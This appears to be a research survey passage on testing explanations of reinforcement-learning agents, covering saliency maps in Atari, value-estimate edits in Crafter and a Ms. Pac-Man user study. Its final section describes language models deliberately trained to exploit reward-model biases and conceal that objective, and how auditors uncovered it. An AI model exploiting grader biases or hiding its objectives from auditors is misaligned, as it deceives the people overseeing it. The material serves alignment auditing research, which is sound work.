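Their first test was in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce around behind it. The tunnel was highly salient, which fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that explanation held in general, the tunnel would stay about as salient when the wall moved sideways. But it became less salient when the researchers moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did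 not restore the original pattern.

This result counts against the story, but the map may still be correct, since the network may have responded to that tunnel in that position. The mistake was to generalise from one tunnel to all of them.

The other two tests were in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths and avoids enemies. Enemies seemed more salient when they were close, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The perturbation maps partly supported this explanation. During ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Distance apparently didn't make the enemies salient, though something that tends to accompany a nearby enemy may have. The object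 maps didn't support the explanation either.

The last test edited the score at the edge of the screen, which was often as salient as the player's character in the saliency maps. The display gives no reward, so it serves as a decoy. Atrey and colleagues reset it to zero every few steps, changed it to random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The edits changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, and the harm was greater when the score changed erratically. The agent therefore depended on the decoy, as the saliency maps had suggested.

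However, the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same under all four edits, so the maps could not show which edits would harm the agent. In the object maps, the four correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were weak, ranging from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text calls only one of them significant, while its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them.

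### Crafter and its 22 achievements

The Atari tests checked whether a map stayed the same after an edit. Editing the state and looking at the critic's value estimate is a more direct test, and it is most informative in a game where every reward source is known.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 × 64 cells. The agent sees only its health, its supplies and the 9 × 7 cells around it. It gathers materials to make tools, which give it access to further materials. It also has to eat, drink and sleep, because it starts to lose health when its food, water or energy runs out.

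In every episode, the agent gets 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as drinking water, making a wood pickaxe or collecting a diamond. It also gets 0.1 for each health point it regains and -0.1 for each one it loses.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used PPO with a discount factor of 0.99 to train an agent in Craftax-Classic. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) introduced this much faster rewrite of Crafter in *Craftax*. It can give the agent its view as 1,345 numbers instead of an image, so an experimenter can edit one object without changing any pixels around it. Naderi and colleagues tested the agent's critic as it stood after 10 billion steps, using states from 10,000 new episodes.

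For each test, they made several versions of a state and used the rules of the game to decide which version should have the highest value. They call this the expected ordering. The success rate is the share of states where the critic's estimates match this ordering.

In the diamond test, for example, the researchers took the state just before the agent collected its first diamond in an episode, when it was facing the diamond with an iron pickaxe in its inventory. They made three edited versions by removing the pickaxe, replacing every visible diamond with stone, or doing both. An agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, so the original state, with both the diamond and the pickaxe, should have the highest value.

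They left out 21 states in which the agent carried enough material to make another iron pickaxe. The critic's input does not show which achievements the agent has completed, so a state with a diamond and the materials for a pickaxe could appear to offer two rewards instead of one.

The other tests followed the same pattern:

| Test | Expected result | States | Success rate | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
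| Diamond | Highest value with diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Highest value with iron and stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Inventory | Late-game items lower the value in both an early and a late scene | 10,000 pairs | 89.06% | 25% |
| Water | Water adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
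| Food | A cow adds most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |

The last column shows how often a critic would pass if it ranked the versions at random. A given version would rank first 25% of the time among four versions and 50% of the time among two. The inventory test requires two separate comparisons to be correct, which would happen 50% × 50% = 25% of the time.

For water and food, the researchers compared differences in value. They set the agent's health to 2 or 9 and its water level to 0 or 9, and for each combination they calculated how much the estimate rose when water was in view. The rise had to be positive and largest at a health of 2 and a water level of 0. Random values would meet both conditions about 23% of the time, because at least one of the four differences is positive with probability 15/16, and the right one is then the largest a quarter of the time.

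Most failures in these two tests occurred when the agent's health was varied. When health was low, water in view raised the critic's value estimate more for a thirsty agent than for one with plenty of water in 98.47% of states. Among thirsty agents, it raised the estimate more at low health than at full health in only 85.63% of states. The critic therefore responded very consistently to thirst but less consistently to the combination of thirst and poor health.

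### Passing without the rule

All six results are far above chance, but a random ranking is easy to beat. We also need to know whether a critic could pass without having learned the rule. In the diamond test, it could. Here are estimates from two imaginary critics:

| State | Critic that uses the rule | Critic that adds two bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and pickaxe | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Diamond only | 0.1 | 0.7 |
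| Pickaxe only | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 |

The second critic adds 0.7 for any visible diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe. It hasn't learned that the pickaxe is needed to get the diamond, but it still ranks the right state first and passes. We can tell the two critics apart by comparing how much the diamond adds with and without the pickaxe. For the first critic, it adds 0.9 with the pickaxe and nothing without it, while for the second it adds 0.7 in both cases. The water and food tests include this kind of comparison, but the success rates for diamond and iron do not.

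The bonus explanation is not very likely here, because carried items generally lowered this critic's estimates in the inventory test, and a bonus for the pickaxe would be an exception. Still, the 95.61% alone does not rule out the bonus explanation.

Another weakness of the diamond, iron and plant tests is that the agent encountered only the version expected to get the highest value. The researchers made the others by editing it. A critic that gave lower values to any unfamiliar combination would pass all three tests. One remedy would be to start from states in which the agent faces a diamond without an iron pickaxe, and then add the pickaxe, so that the state expected to get the highest value is an edited one.

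The inventory test avoids this problem. The edited version should have a higher value than the real one in the late scene and a lower value in the early scene. A critic that simply assigned lower values to unfamiliar states would get only the early scene right.

Naderi and colleagues also ran the diamond, iron and plant tests on copies of the critic saved during training. The success rates were noisy at first and rose once the agent began to complete the relevant achievement. This suggests that the rankings came from experience with the rewards. It is better evidence than comparing the success rates with chance, because the network's design and the edits were the same throughout.

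### Why a pickaxe lowers the value

The critic's estimate is high at the start of an episode, falls quickly as the agent completes achievements, and then stays close to zero. In one episode from the paper, the agent had completed almost every achievement except the diamond by step 300, and the estimate stayed very low until the agent found a diamond at step 610.

The network has no memory, so it cannot count the achievements directly. Naderi and colleagues suspected that it was using the inventory as a record of them. They took a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe, one after another. The value estimate generally fell, even though tools help the agent get more rewards.

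For the larger test, they took one state from 20% of the way through each episode and another from 80%, and swapped the 12 inventory entries between them. The late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes for 8,906 of the 10,000 pairs (89.06%). Leaving out 100 pairs with identical inventories raised the rate to 89.96%.

A value attribution that gave the pickaxe a negative share would misstate the reward rule, since Crafter does not penalise an agent for carrying one. It would still describe the critic accurately, because in normal play an agent carrying a pickaxe has made it and already collected the reward for doing so. However, the inventory is an incomplete record of collected rewards. The six tools and the diamond stay in it permanently, but drinking, sleeping and defeating a zombie are not recorded there.

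Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has learned that the world contains a finite amount of reward. The edits clearly support the narrower claim that late-game items lower the estimate, but this could have other causes.

One is discounting. In the episode above, the diamond was 310 steps away at step 300. Even a critic that predicted exactly when the agent would collect it would value it at only 0.99³¹⁰ × 1 = 0.04. An estimate close to zero therefore doesn't mean that the critic treats the rewards as used up, because the estimate would also be close to zero if a large reward were certain but several hundred steps away.

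The effect is even larger at the start of an episode. Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, trained an expert agent that took a median of 712 steps to collect a diamond. A diamond collected at that point adds less than 0.001 to the value of the starting state, although collecting one is among the hardest achievements in the game and gives the same reward as any other.

The items may also indicate that the episode will end soon. The median episode lasted 632 steps, so a state 80% of the way through it had about 126 steps left. A critic could have learned that agents with iron tools tend to die soon, which would lower its estimate even if achievements remained.

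More specific edits could separate these explanations. If the critic uses items as a record of achievements, the first piece of stone should lower the estimate, but going from five pieces to nine should hardly change it. If it uses them as a clock, larger piles might lower the estimate further. The estimate fell gradually when the researchers added the first few tools, which fits the record explanation better because an agent with a stone pickaxe is usually still early in the game.

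It is also unclear whether the lower estimate is a mistake. Suppose an experimenter gives the agent a stone pickaxe at the start of an episode. The reward for making one is still available, so the agent could earn as much as before. But the part of the network that chooses actions also receives the inventory as input, and the agent may not make a pickaxe when it already has one. It would then miss the reward, and the lower estimate would be correct. Researchers could settle this by running the agent from the edited state. Craftax makes this fairly easy because, as Matthews and colleagues explain, the program holds the whole game state in a single object.

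### The episodes that end in lava

In 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes, the agent died by walking into lava. The figure was 78.0% in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% in the others. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the reward rule. In their version of the game, entering lava ends the episode without any penalty, while starving reduces the reward by 0.1 for every health point lost. An agent with few rewards left to collect can therefore do better by ending the episode.

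Once no achievements are left, the agent can only lose points by living on, even if it recovers lost health. If it loses a health point now and regains it 25 steps later, the discounted total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁵ = −0.022.

PPO would strengthen this behaviour during training because it makes an action more likely when the result is better than the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic gives a state beside the lava a value of −0.05. Stepping into the lava gives exactly 0, which is 0.05 above that estimate, so the agent becomes more likely to do it again.

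The critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of the last states before the agent entered the lava. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of these states, and health was full in 57.2%. The paper calls states with a negative estimate "depressed" and compares the agent to people who have lost their sense of meaning. This is the kind of story that Atrey and colleagues warned about, since the comparison adds nothing that an edit could test, while the explanation in terms of reward makes predictions.

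A simpler explanation is that many of these deaths were accidents. Lava is found in the mountains, where the agent also looks for diamonds, and the agent still chooses its actions partly at random. The low food and water levels count against this, because accidents should also happen to well-fed agents. But we would need to know how often food, water or energy is that low at other times late in an episode. The negative estimates are also harder to interpret than they seem, because a critic that correctly predicted the agent was about to enter the lava would have given an estimate of zero.

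The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying. It no longer ended its episodes this way, and it was much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants, the two hardest achievements. The penalty would also teach an agent to avoid accidents, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is correct.

Park and colleagues' results give some support to the reward explanation. They trained agents with memory in the same version of the game and found that, without a death penalty, the agents ended their episodes early once they could unlock no more achievements. Because these agents had memory, a lack of memory alone does not explain the early endings. With a death penalty of 10, the agents survived for 7,887 steps on average.

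The lava also shows that an experimenter can be wrong about a reward source in a game with published rules. Under Hafner's rules for the original Crafter, lava reduces the agent's health to zero and each lost health point reduces the reward by 0.1, so walking into lava at full health would reduce it by 0.9. An exact calculation from these rules would give the wrong component value for health in the version that Naderi and colleagues describe.

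### Who decides the right order

The expected orderings come from the researchers' knowledge of the game and don't always follow from its rules. In the iron test, for example, a state with iron and a stone pickaxe is expected to have the highest value. But a critic that has learned every rule may fail this test if it has no information about which achievements the agent has completed. When the pickaxe is missing, the critic may count the reward for making one as still available. If the agent would need 30 steps to make the pickaxe and mine the iron, those two rewards are worth about 0.99³⁰ × 2 = 1.48, compared with 1 for mining the iron immediately. Counting only these rewards, the critic would rank the state without the pickaxe higher, even though it had correctly learned what mining iron requires.

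Naderi and colleagues removed 3,281 states from the iron test because the agent was carrying enough material to make another stone pickaxe. This excludes cases where the agent could make one quickly, but not those where it had to collect wood first. The remaining cases may partly explain why iron scored lower than diamond, because the materials for a stone pickaxe are common, while an iron pickaxe needs coal and iron as well as wood.

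The same problem appeared with stone, which an agent can mine only with a wood pickaxe. The critic typically gave a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. The researchers attribute this to the strong effect of the inventory and list it as a limitation of their method for very common materials. They are probably right, but a low success rate should count as evidence against the critic having learned a rule if a high one counts as evidence for it. Otherwise the claim could become unfalsifiable. Writing down the expected orderings before looking at the critic's outputs would help.

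### States that never occur in play

Saliency methods often blur or cover part of an image, which produces pictures the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues say these edits are not "naturalistic" and that the network's output for them may be meaningless. Editing the game's internal state avoids this problem because the game then draws the picture, but the state can still be one that never occurs. For example, in one of their own edits to Amidar, the score started at 3,000 and counted down.

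Some of the Crafter edits have the same weakness. An agent that hasn't made an iron pickaxe yet can face a diamond without one in normal play. But when the researchers gave a late scene an early inventory, the agent could end up without a pickaxe in a tunnel that it could only have dug with one. The critic never trained on such states, so its estimates there depend on how the network generalises. The critic could therefore rank these states wrongly despite having learned the rule, or correctly by luck.

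An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. The researchers acknowledge that replacing diamonds with stone removed a reward but added something the agent could mine. An unripe plant also has some value, because it may ripen later. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for edits that accidentally change something else that matters. Repeating a test with several replacements, such as stone, grass and sand, would show how much the result depends on the choice.

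A simple way to reduce the problem is to look for matching states in the recorded episodes. The 10,000 episodes contain more than 9.4 million steps, so there may be many real states in which the agent faces a diamond without an iron pickaxe. Comparisons between real states would be less controlled than those between edited states, since other features would differ too. But if both gave similar results, unfamiliarity would be a less likely explanation.

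### From a ranking to a share

Even a perfect ranking doesn't give a value attribution. Suppose the critic's estimate is 1.20 with the diamond and 1.19 without it. The ranking is correct, but the diamond adds only 0.01 to the estimate, although the agent is about to collect 1 point for it. To check whether tiny differences affected the diamond result, Naderi and colleagues required a margin of at least 0.00001. The success rate stayed the same, but a margin that small doesn't show whether the diamond added about as much as it should.

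The plant test comes closer, because the paper also gives the average size of the difference. A ripe plant had a value 0.652 higher than an unripe one. This is reasonable, because if the agent had to wait 105 steps for the unripe plant to ripen, discounting would reduce the value of its reward from 1 to about 0.35, a difference of 0.65. But the edit measures only the effect of ripeness and not the plant's whole share of the estimate, so the same difference would also appear if the critic valued the ripe plant at 0.65 and the unripe one at nothing.

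The tests also cover only a few situations. The diamond and plant states come from the moment just before the agent succeeded, so the tests show little about how the critic values a distant diamond. All the results come from one agent, trained from one random seed. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the diamond test, 94.92% to 96.27%, reflects the choice of episodes but not variation between agents.

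### Training again without one reward

A stronger test would change the reward itself. Researchers could train a second agent in the same game with the reward for collecting a diamond set to zero. Diamonds would still appear and the agent could still mine them, but they would be decoys. The researchers would then apply the same edits to the same states and compare the two critics.

If the first critic responds to the diamond because of its reward, the second should respond to it much less. The second critic should usually rank the states without the pickaxe higher, because carried items lower the estimate and the diamond no longer makes up for this. Its success rate on the original test would then be well below 25%. If it still ranked the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe first in 90% of states, the original result would mostly reflect something other than the reward, such as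 that version being the only unedited one.

The difference between the two critics' estimates is not yet the diamond's share, because the second agent may behave differently. It might spend less time in caves, for example, and lose less health to skeletons. To measure the share, the researchers would have to hold the first agent's policy π fixed and train two new critics on its play, one with all the rewards and one without the diamond's. For a fixed policy, values add up, so

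V_π(all rewards) − V_π(all rewards except the diamond) = V_π(diamond only)

This gives the diamond's component value under the policy, apart from errors in the two critics, and provides a reference for judging the effect of an edit on the original critic. Training a new agent tests whether the critic's response depends on the reward, while training new critics for the old policy shows how large the response should be.

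Each version would need several random seeds, because agents trained on identical rewards can also differ. The training time is manageable. Park and colleagues trained an agent for 10 billion steps in about 10 hours on a single graphics card, so removing each of the 22 achievement rewards in turn, with five seeds each, would take about 1,100 hours.

Their own agents would be a convenient place to start. They trained two that differed only in that one received an extra reward of 0.1 for each item it gained. This first agent gets a reward for every new piece of stone, while the second gets one only for its first piece. If a critic's response to an edit reflects the rewards it trained on, a state with plenty of stone left to mine should raise the first critic's estimate more than the second's.

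## Ms. Pac-Man under four reward rules: whether people can name the right one

Training several agents on different rewards in the same game also lets researchers test explanations on people. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward rule. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. The researchers knew the right answers because they had written the rules.

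### Four agents and 320 questions

The player in Ms. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The four reward rules were:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | 1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 1 for each pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | 0.5 for every step alive |
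| Lose a life | −0.5 for every step alive |

The researchers chose goals that lead to visibly different play. One of them, "lose a life", makes no sense to a human player. They included it because people debugging an agent need to recognise strange behaviour as well as sensible behaviour.

The researchers picked 20 game states and used four methods to explain what each of the four agents would do in each state, which made 320 questions. Each participant answered 16 questions, four per method, and each question received five answers. Each picture of the game therefore appeared equally often with each reward rule, so someone who looked only at the picture would be right 25% of the time on average, however well they knew the game.

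The four explanations were:

- a video of the same agent playing on from a similar moment in its recorded episodes
- a chart of the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps, with a short summary written by the language model GPT-4o
- a saliency map for the agent's next action
- a sentence naming the next action

### A list of rewards in place of a total

The reward summary relies on temporal reward decomposition, which Towers and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper, the source of the drone example. For each action, the critic outputs a list of N + 1 numbers, with the expected discounted reward for each of the next N steps and a final number for everything later:

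E[r₀], E[γr₁], …, E[γᴺ⁻¹r_N₋₁], E[γᴺr_N + γᴺ⁺¹r_N₊₁ + …]

The list adds up to the Q-value for the same reason that the reward types in Cliffworld did, and the agent uses the sum to choose its actions.

Each number has its own training target. The learning rule looks at the next state, takes the list for the action with the highest total there, discounts it and moves every number one place later. The reward just received fills the empty first place, and the last two numbers merge. On the coin-and-gem walk, with N = 2 and γ = 0.9, the target for the start develops like this:

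| | This step | Next step | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| List for the state after the coin | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| The same list, discounted | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Target for the start | 2 | 0 | 8.1 |

Only the "later" number has a target that includes its own estimate. The targets for the others trace back to real rewards within N steps, much as in temporal policy decomposition. The critic can predict further ahead without a longer list by grouping steps. Six numbers that each cover five steps span as much time as 30 single-step numbers, but they don't show the exact step of each reward.

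An existing agent has only the single output, so the researchers train a new network to imitate it. The new network learns first from the old agent's stored experience and then from its own play, while an extra training term pulls its choices towards the old agent's. This takes far less play than training from scratch, but the resulting list describes the new network rather than the old one. In the runs for which the paper gives final scores, the new agents scored 399 against the old agent's 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. The 13% higher score in Ms. Pac-Man suggests that the new agents were not exact copies.

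To check accuracy, Towers and colleagues compared these scores and measured the difference between the sum of the list and the old agent's Q-value. This difference became small. Both checks test only totals, so a list with rewards at the wrong steps could pass. Towers and colleagues judged the timing by eye. In the states they show, the Space Invaders agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps and the Breakout agent every 15, which fits how often an agent can shoot an alien or break a brick.

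A stronger check would run the agent many times from the same state and record when rewards arrive. Training capped each reward in these games at 1, so an expected reward of 0.8 can be read as the probability of a reward, which should arrive in about 80% of runs. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same work in more detail, includes a Breakout example with an expected reward of 1.03. This prediction is slightly wrong even without a test, because a probability can't exceed 1.

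The language model can introduce errors of its own. In another Breakout example from the thesis, the highest expected reward was 0.27, or a 27% chance of breaking a brick at that step. GPT-4o summarized this as likely, "with a high level of confidence". Anyone who read only the summary would have badly misjudged the network's prediction, even if the prediction itself was exactly right.

### Which goals people recognised

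People named the right goal 53.0% of the time with the video, 34.9% with the reward summary, 28.7% with the sentence and 22.5% with the saliency map. Towers also gives the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100 per cell:

| Goal | Video | Reward summary | Next action | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
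| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |

Pure guessing would usually produce between 16 and 34 correct answers in a cell. All four results for the video are above that range, compared with only one for the reward summary, one for the sentence and none for the map.

With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with about 5 if everyone had guessed. Most of the mistakes involved goals that look alike in play. People mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent 46 times, more often than they recognised it, probably because an agent has to eat dots on its way to the pills. They also mistook the agent that was trying to lose a life for the pill-and-ghost agent 28 times, since both chase ghosts. One participant wondered whether an agent had meant to be eaten or had just played badly. The doubt was reasonable,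 because the researchers had noticed that the agents sometimes made poor moves.

### The minus sign

The reward summary did well only on "lose a life", with 50.5% correct. Towers and colleagues explain that this is the only rule with negative rewards, so a minus sign is enough to identify it.

For the three goals with positive rewards, people seem to have learned almost nothing from the summary except that the goal was not "lose a life." They chose that option in only 24 of 299 answers. Of the other 275 answers, 89 (32%) were right, about what they would have scored by guessing among the three remaining goals.

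A method could score 50% on this test by revealing only whether the rewards are positive or negative, because people would always recognise "lose a life" and guess correctly on a third of the other questions. That is well above the 34.9% that people scored with the summary and close to the 53.0% for the video.

The minus sign comes from the way the researchers wrote the rule, and another rule could produce the same behaviour without it. If the agent stays alive for T steps, its total discounted reward is

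−0.5 × (1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = −0.5 × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this equals −50 + 50γᵀ. Suppose instead that the agent gets nothing while it is alive and 50 when it loses its life. The total is then 50γᵀ, which is always 50 higher. Every way of playing ranks the same under both rules, so they have the same best policy, but the second has no negative rewards. The agent might find it harder to learn from one delayed reward, but a version of the study with this rule would show how much people understand without the cue.

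The chart may also explain some of the confusion. People mistook the surviving agent for the dot-eating one 42 times and recognised it only 27 times. Surviving gives a reward of 0.5 on every step, while eating dots gives 1 every two or three steps, an average of 0.33 to 0.5 per step. If the network can't predict exactly when the agent will reach each dot, it spreads the expected reward over several steps, and the two charts start to look the same.

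### Why the map and the sentence failed

With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal:

| True goal | Most common answer | Times chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts | 30 | 27 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive | 33 | 21 |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts | 33 | 27 |
| Lose a life | Eat dots | 37 | 16 |

Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently misread the maps because the features they think matter for a goal differ from those the network relies on. The evidence for this is uneven, since a gap of 30 to 27 could easily be chance, but one of 37 to 16 is harder to explain that way.

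The maps also don't show whether the agent is seeking or avoiding what they highlight, which people would need to know. An accurate map could highlight the same ghost for an agent that runs away from it and for one that runs towards it, because the ghost matters to both. One participant said it was unclear whether the highlighted areas were places to escape to or things the agent was interested in. The low score therefore doesn't show that the maps were inaccurate. Testing their accuracy would require something like the game edits that Atrey and colleagues used to test explanations they had drawn from saliency maps.

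The sentence naming the next action was accurate but rarely helped. Its only good result was 46 correct answers for "survive", but people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers with this method. Choosing it that often regardless of the agent would have given them about 36 correct answers.

Readers also had no way to work out the answer to many of these questions. In 9 of the 20 game states, agents with different goals had the same best action, so the same sentence described both. As with the two equal routes in the chain, the right answer was "undetermined", but the survey didn't offer that option.

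### Confident and wrong

Participants rated their confidence in every answer. After each set of four questions, they also rated from 1 to 5 how easy the explanation made it to identify the goal and how well it helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Answers given with confidence | Accuracy of those answers | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
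| Reward summary | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With the saliency map, people said they were "confident" or "very confident" in almost half their answers, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

The ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although the sentence barely helped them. They rated the reward summary lowest, although it had the second-highest accuracy. The 32 people who said they understood little or nothing from the summary got 42% of its questions right, while the 40 who said they mostly or completely understood it got 32%. The difference could be chance, but if the ratings were a useful measure of understanding, the second group should have scored higher.

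Confidence tracked accuracy only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. This makes sense because some clips were much clearer than others and people could tell. If an explanation contains no information about the goal, nobody can do better than chance, however confident they are. Yet people were still worryingly confident with the map and the sentence. A developer who doesn't know an agent's goal therefore can't tell from their own confidence whether an explanation is informative like the video or uninformative like the map.

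Judging explanations by how plausible people find them is therefore risky. Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used different explanations and questions and also found that people performed poorly while feeling confident.

Rushing may explain some of the low scores. The survey had no attention checks, and most people spent only three to six minutes on the 16 questions. Almost everyone who took more than eight minutes scored above 35%. The correlation between time and accuracy was 0.325, which Towers considers too weak to establish a link. But a correlation of that size among 100 people is unlikely to be due to chance, so more careful readers might have done somewhat better. Accuracy didn't improve with practice, since participants never learned whether they were right. It was 31.7% on the first question and 30.7% on the last.

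### What a right or wrong answer can tell us

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on ratings, which measure what people think of an explanation rather than whether they can use it. One objective alternative is to ask people to predict the agent's next action, which is easy to score. But an agent may take thousands of actions in an episode, and predicting one reveals little about their overall purpose. Asking people to name the agent's goal covers the whole episode, and researchers can check the answers against the reward rule. The main drawback is that researchers have to write several reward rules and train an agent on each.

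Each answer is objectively right or wrong, but a wrong answer can have three causes: the explanation misdescribes the agent, it is accurate but doesn't reveal the goal, or it reveals the goal and people misread it. The test scores all three the same. For the reward summary, researchers could separate them by giving the 40 predicted rewards to a program that has the four reward rules built in. If the program could name the goals, the predictions contained enough information and the problem was how they were presented. If it couldn't, researchers would need to compare the predictions with the rewards the agent went on to collect.

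A right answer doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. A program that copied the reward rule from the game's code and printed "this agent's goal is to eat dots" would score 100% without examining the network. Gyevnar and Towers accept that an explanation can't state the full goal, because that would defeat the purpose of the test.

But this restriction also excludes some good explanations. Towers suggests combining the list of future rewards with the separate reward types of Juozapaitis and colleagues. This would give a full value attribution, showing when each reward will come and what it will come from. In the Ms. Pac-Man test, however, every reward for the dot-eating agent would be labeled "dots", so people could read the answer from the labels.

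The video's success is limited in a different way, because people inferred the goal from how the agent played and didn't need to know anything about its critic. This worked because the researchers had chosen goals that look different in play, unlike getting the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. A list of expected rewards could distinguish the two versions of "lose a life", but a video couldn't, since the best play is the same under both.

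Researchers could test whether an explanation depends on the trained network by applying the same method to a network with scrambled weights. If people still named the original agent's goal, the information must have come from somewhere else, such as the wording of the summary. This check would expose the program that copies the reward rule, but it would not remove the minus sign, which comes from the network's predictions.

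Naming an agent's overall goal also takes less detail than explaining a particular value estimate. Huber and colleagues, in one of the two earlier studies, came closer to value attribution by asking people to pick the two reward sources an agent prioritised most. But even a correct list of reward sources may leave out what the agent is doing at the moment. Suppose the agent whose goal is to survive heads for an energy pill because blue ghosts can't hurt it. "Survive" is the right survey answer, and all of the agent's value comes from staying alive, but someone watching would want to know about the pill.

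Gyevnar and Towers call such an intermediate aim a sub-goal and say they know of no objective method for determining an agent's "true" one. Researchers might have to choose the states and label the sub-goals by hand. They can't read the sub-goal off the reward rule, because the pill gives no reward of its own under the survival rule.

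## Language models trained with a hidden objective: whether auditors find it

People in the Ms. Pac-Man study picked an agent's goal from a list of four, but someone auditing a language model for hidden objectives has no such list. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors do. One group trains a model to pursue an objective that it won't reveal, and a second group, which doesn't know the objective, investigates the model.

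### A model that pleases its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. If the reward model has a bias, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, the language model can earn reward by exploiting the bias instead of being helpful. Marks and colleagues trained a language model whose objective was to exploit as many of these biases as possible.

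Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the original model's training and repeat it in a simpler form on a public model, Llama 3.3 70B. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault to study it.) Both models first learned from synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. The original model then learned to act on these biases from example answers and reinforcement learning. The replication instead used pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the one that exploited more biases. Both teams also trained their models to keep the objective secret.

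An auditing game only works if the model really has the planted objective. To check this, Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of the second stage of training. A model that had only learned a set of habits would not be expected to change its behaviour on those five, but their model also exploited them more often after training. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way.

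Four human teams audited the original model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activations into features that each tend to respond to a particular topic. The training data was unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the biases, which auditors of an ordinary model can't count on finding.

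Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game in 2025. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were again key to finding the objective. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rates may be lower on other models.

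Small differences in training can change which methods work. Marks and colleagues had some success with two unusual prompts. One made the model write the user's next message, which revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. The other made it continue a description of "the assistant" in the third person, which did so in 11.4%. On the replicated model, both rates were close to zero. Sheshadri and colleagues did find a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents about biases, but they already knew the objective when they picked this feature out of the 20 most active ones. In the original model the feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor who didn't know the objective might well have passed over it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

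### An objective instead of a value

The known answer in these games is an objective or a behaviour, whereas in value attribution it is a set of amounts that add up to a value estimate. An auditor can win by reporting that the model exploits reward models, without saying how much of the model's expected reward comes from chocolate or any other source.

There may also be no critic to explain. Some forms of reinforcement learning for language models train a critic, but people use the finished model without it, and training on pairs of answers doesn't need one. Models learn many planted behaviours by imitating examples or reading documents rather than from reward. Such a model has no reward sources or component values.

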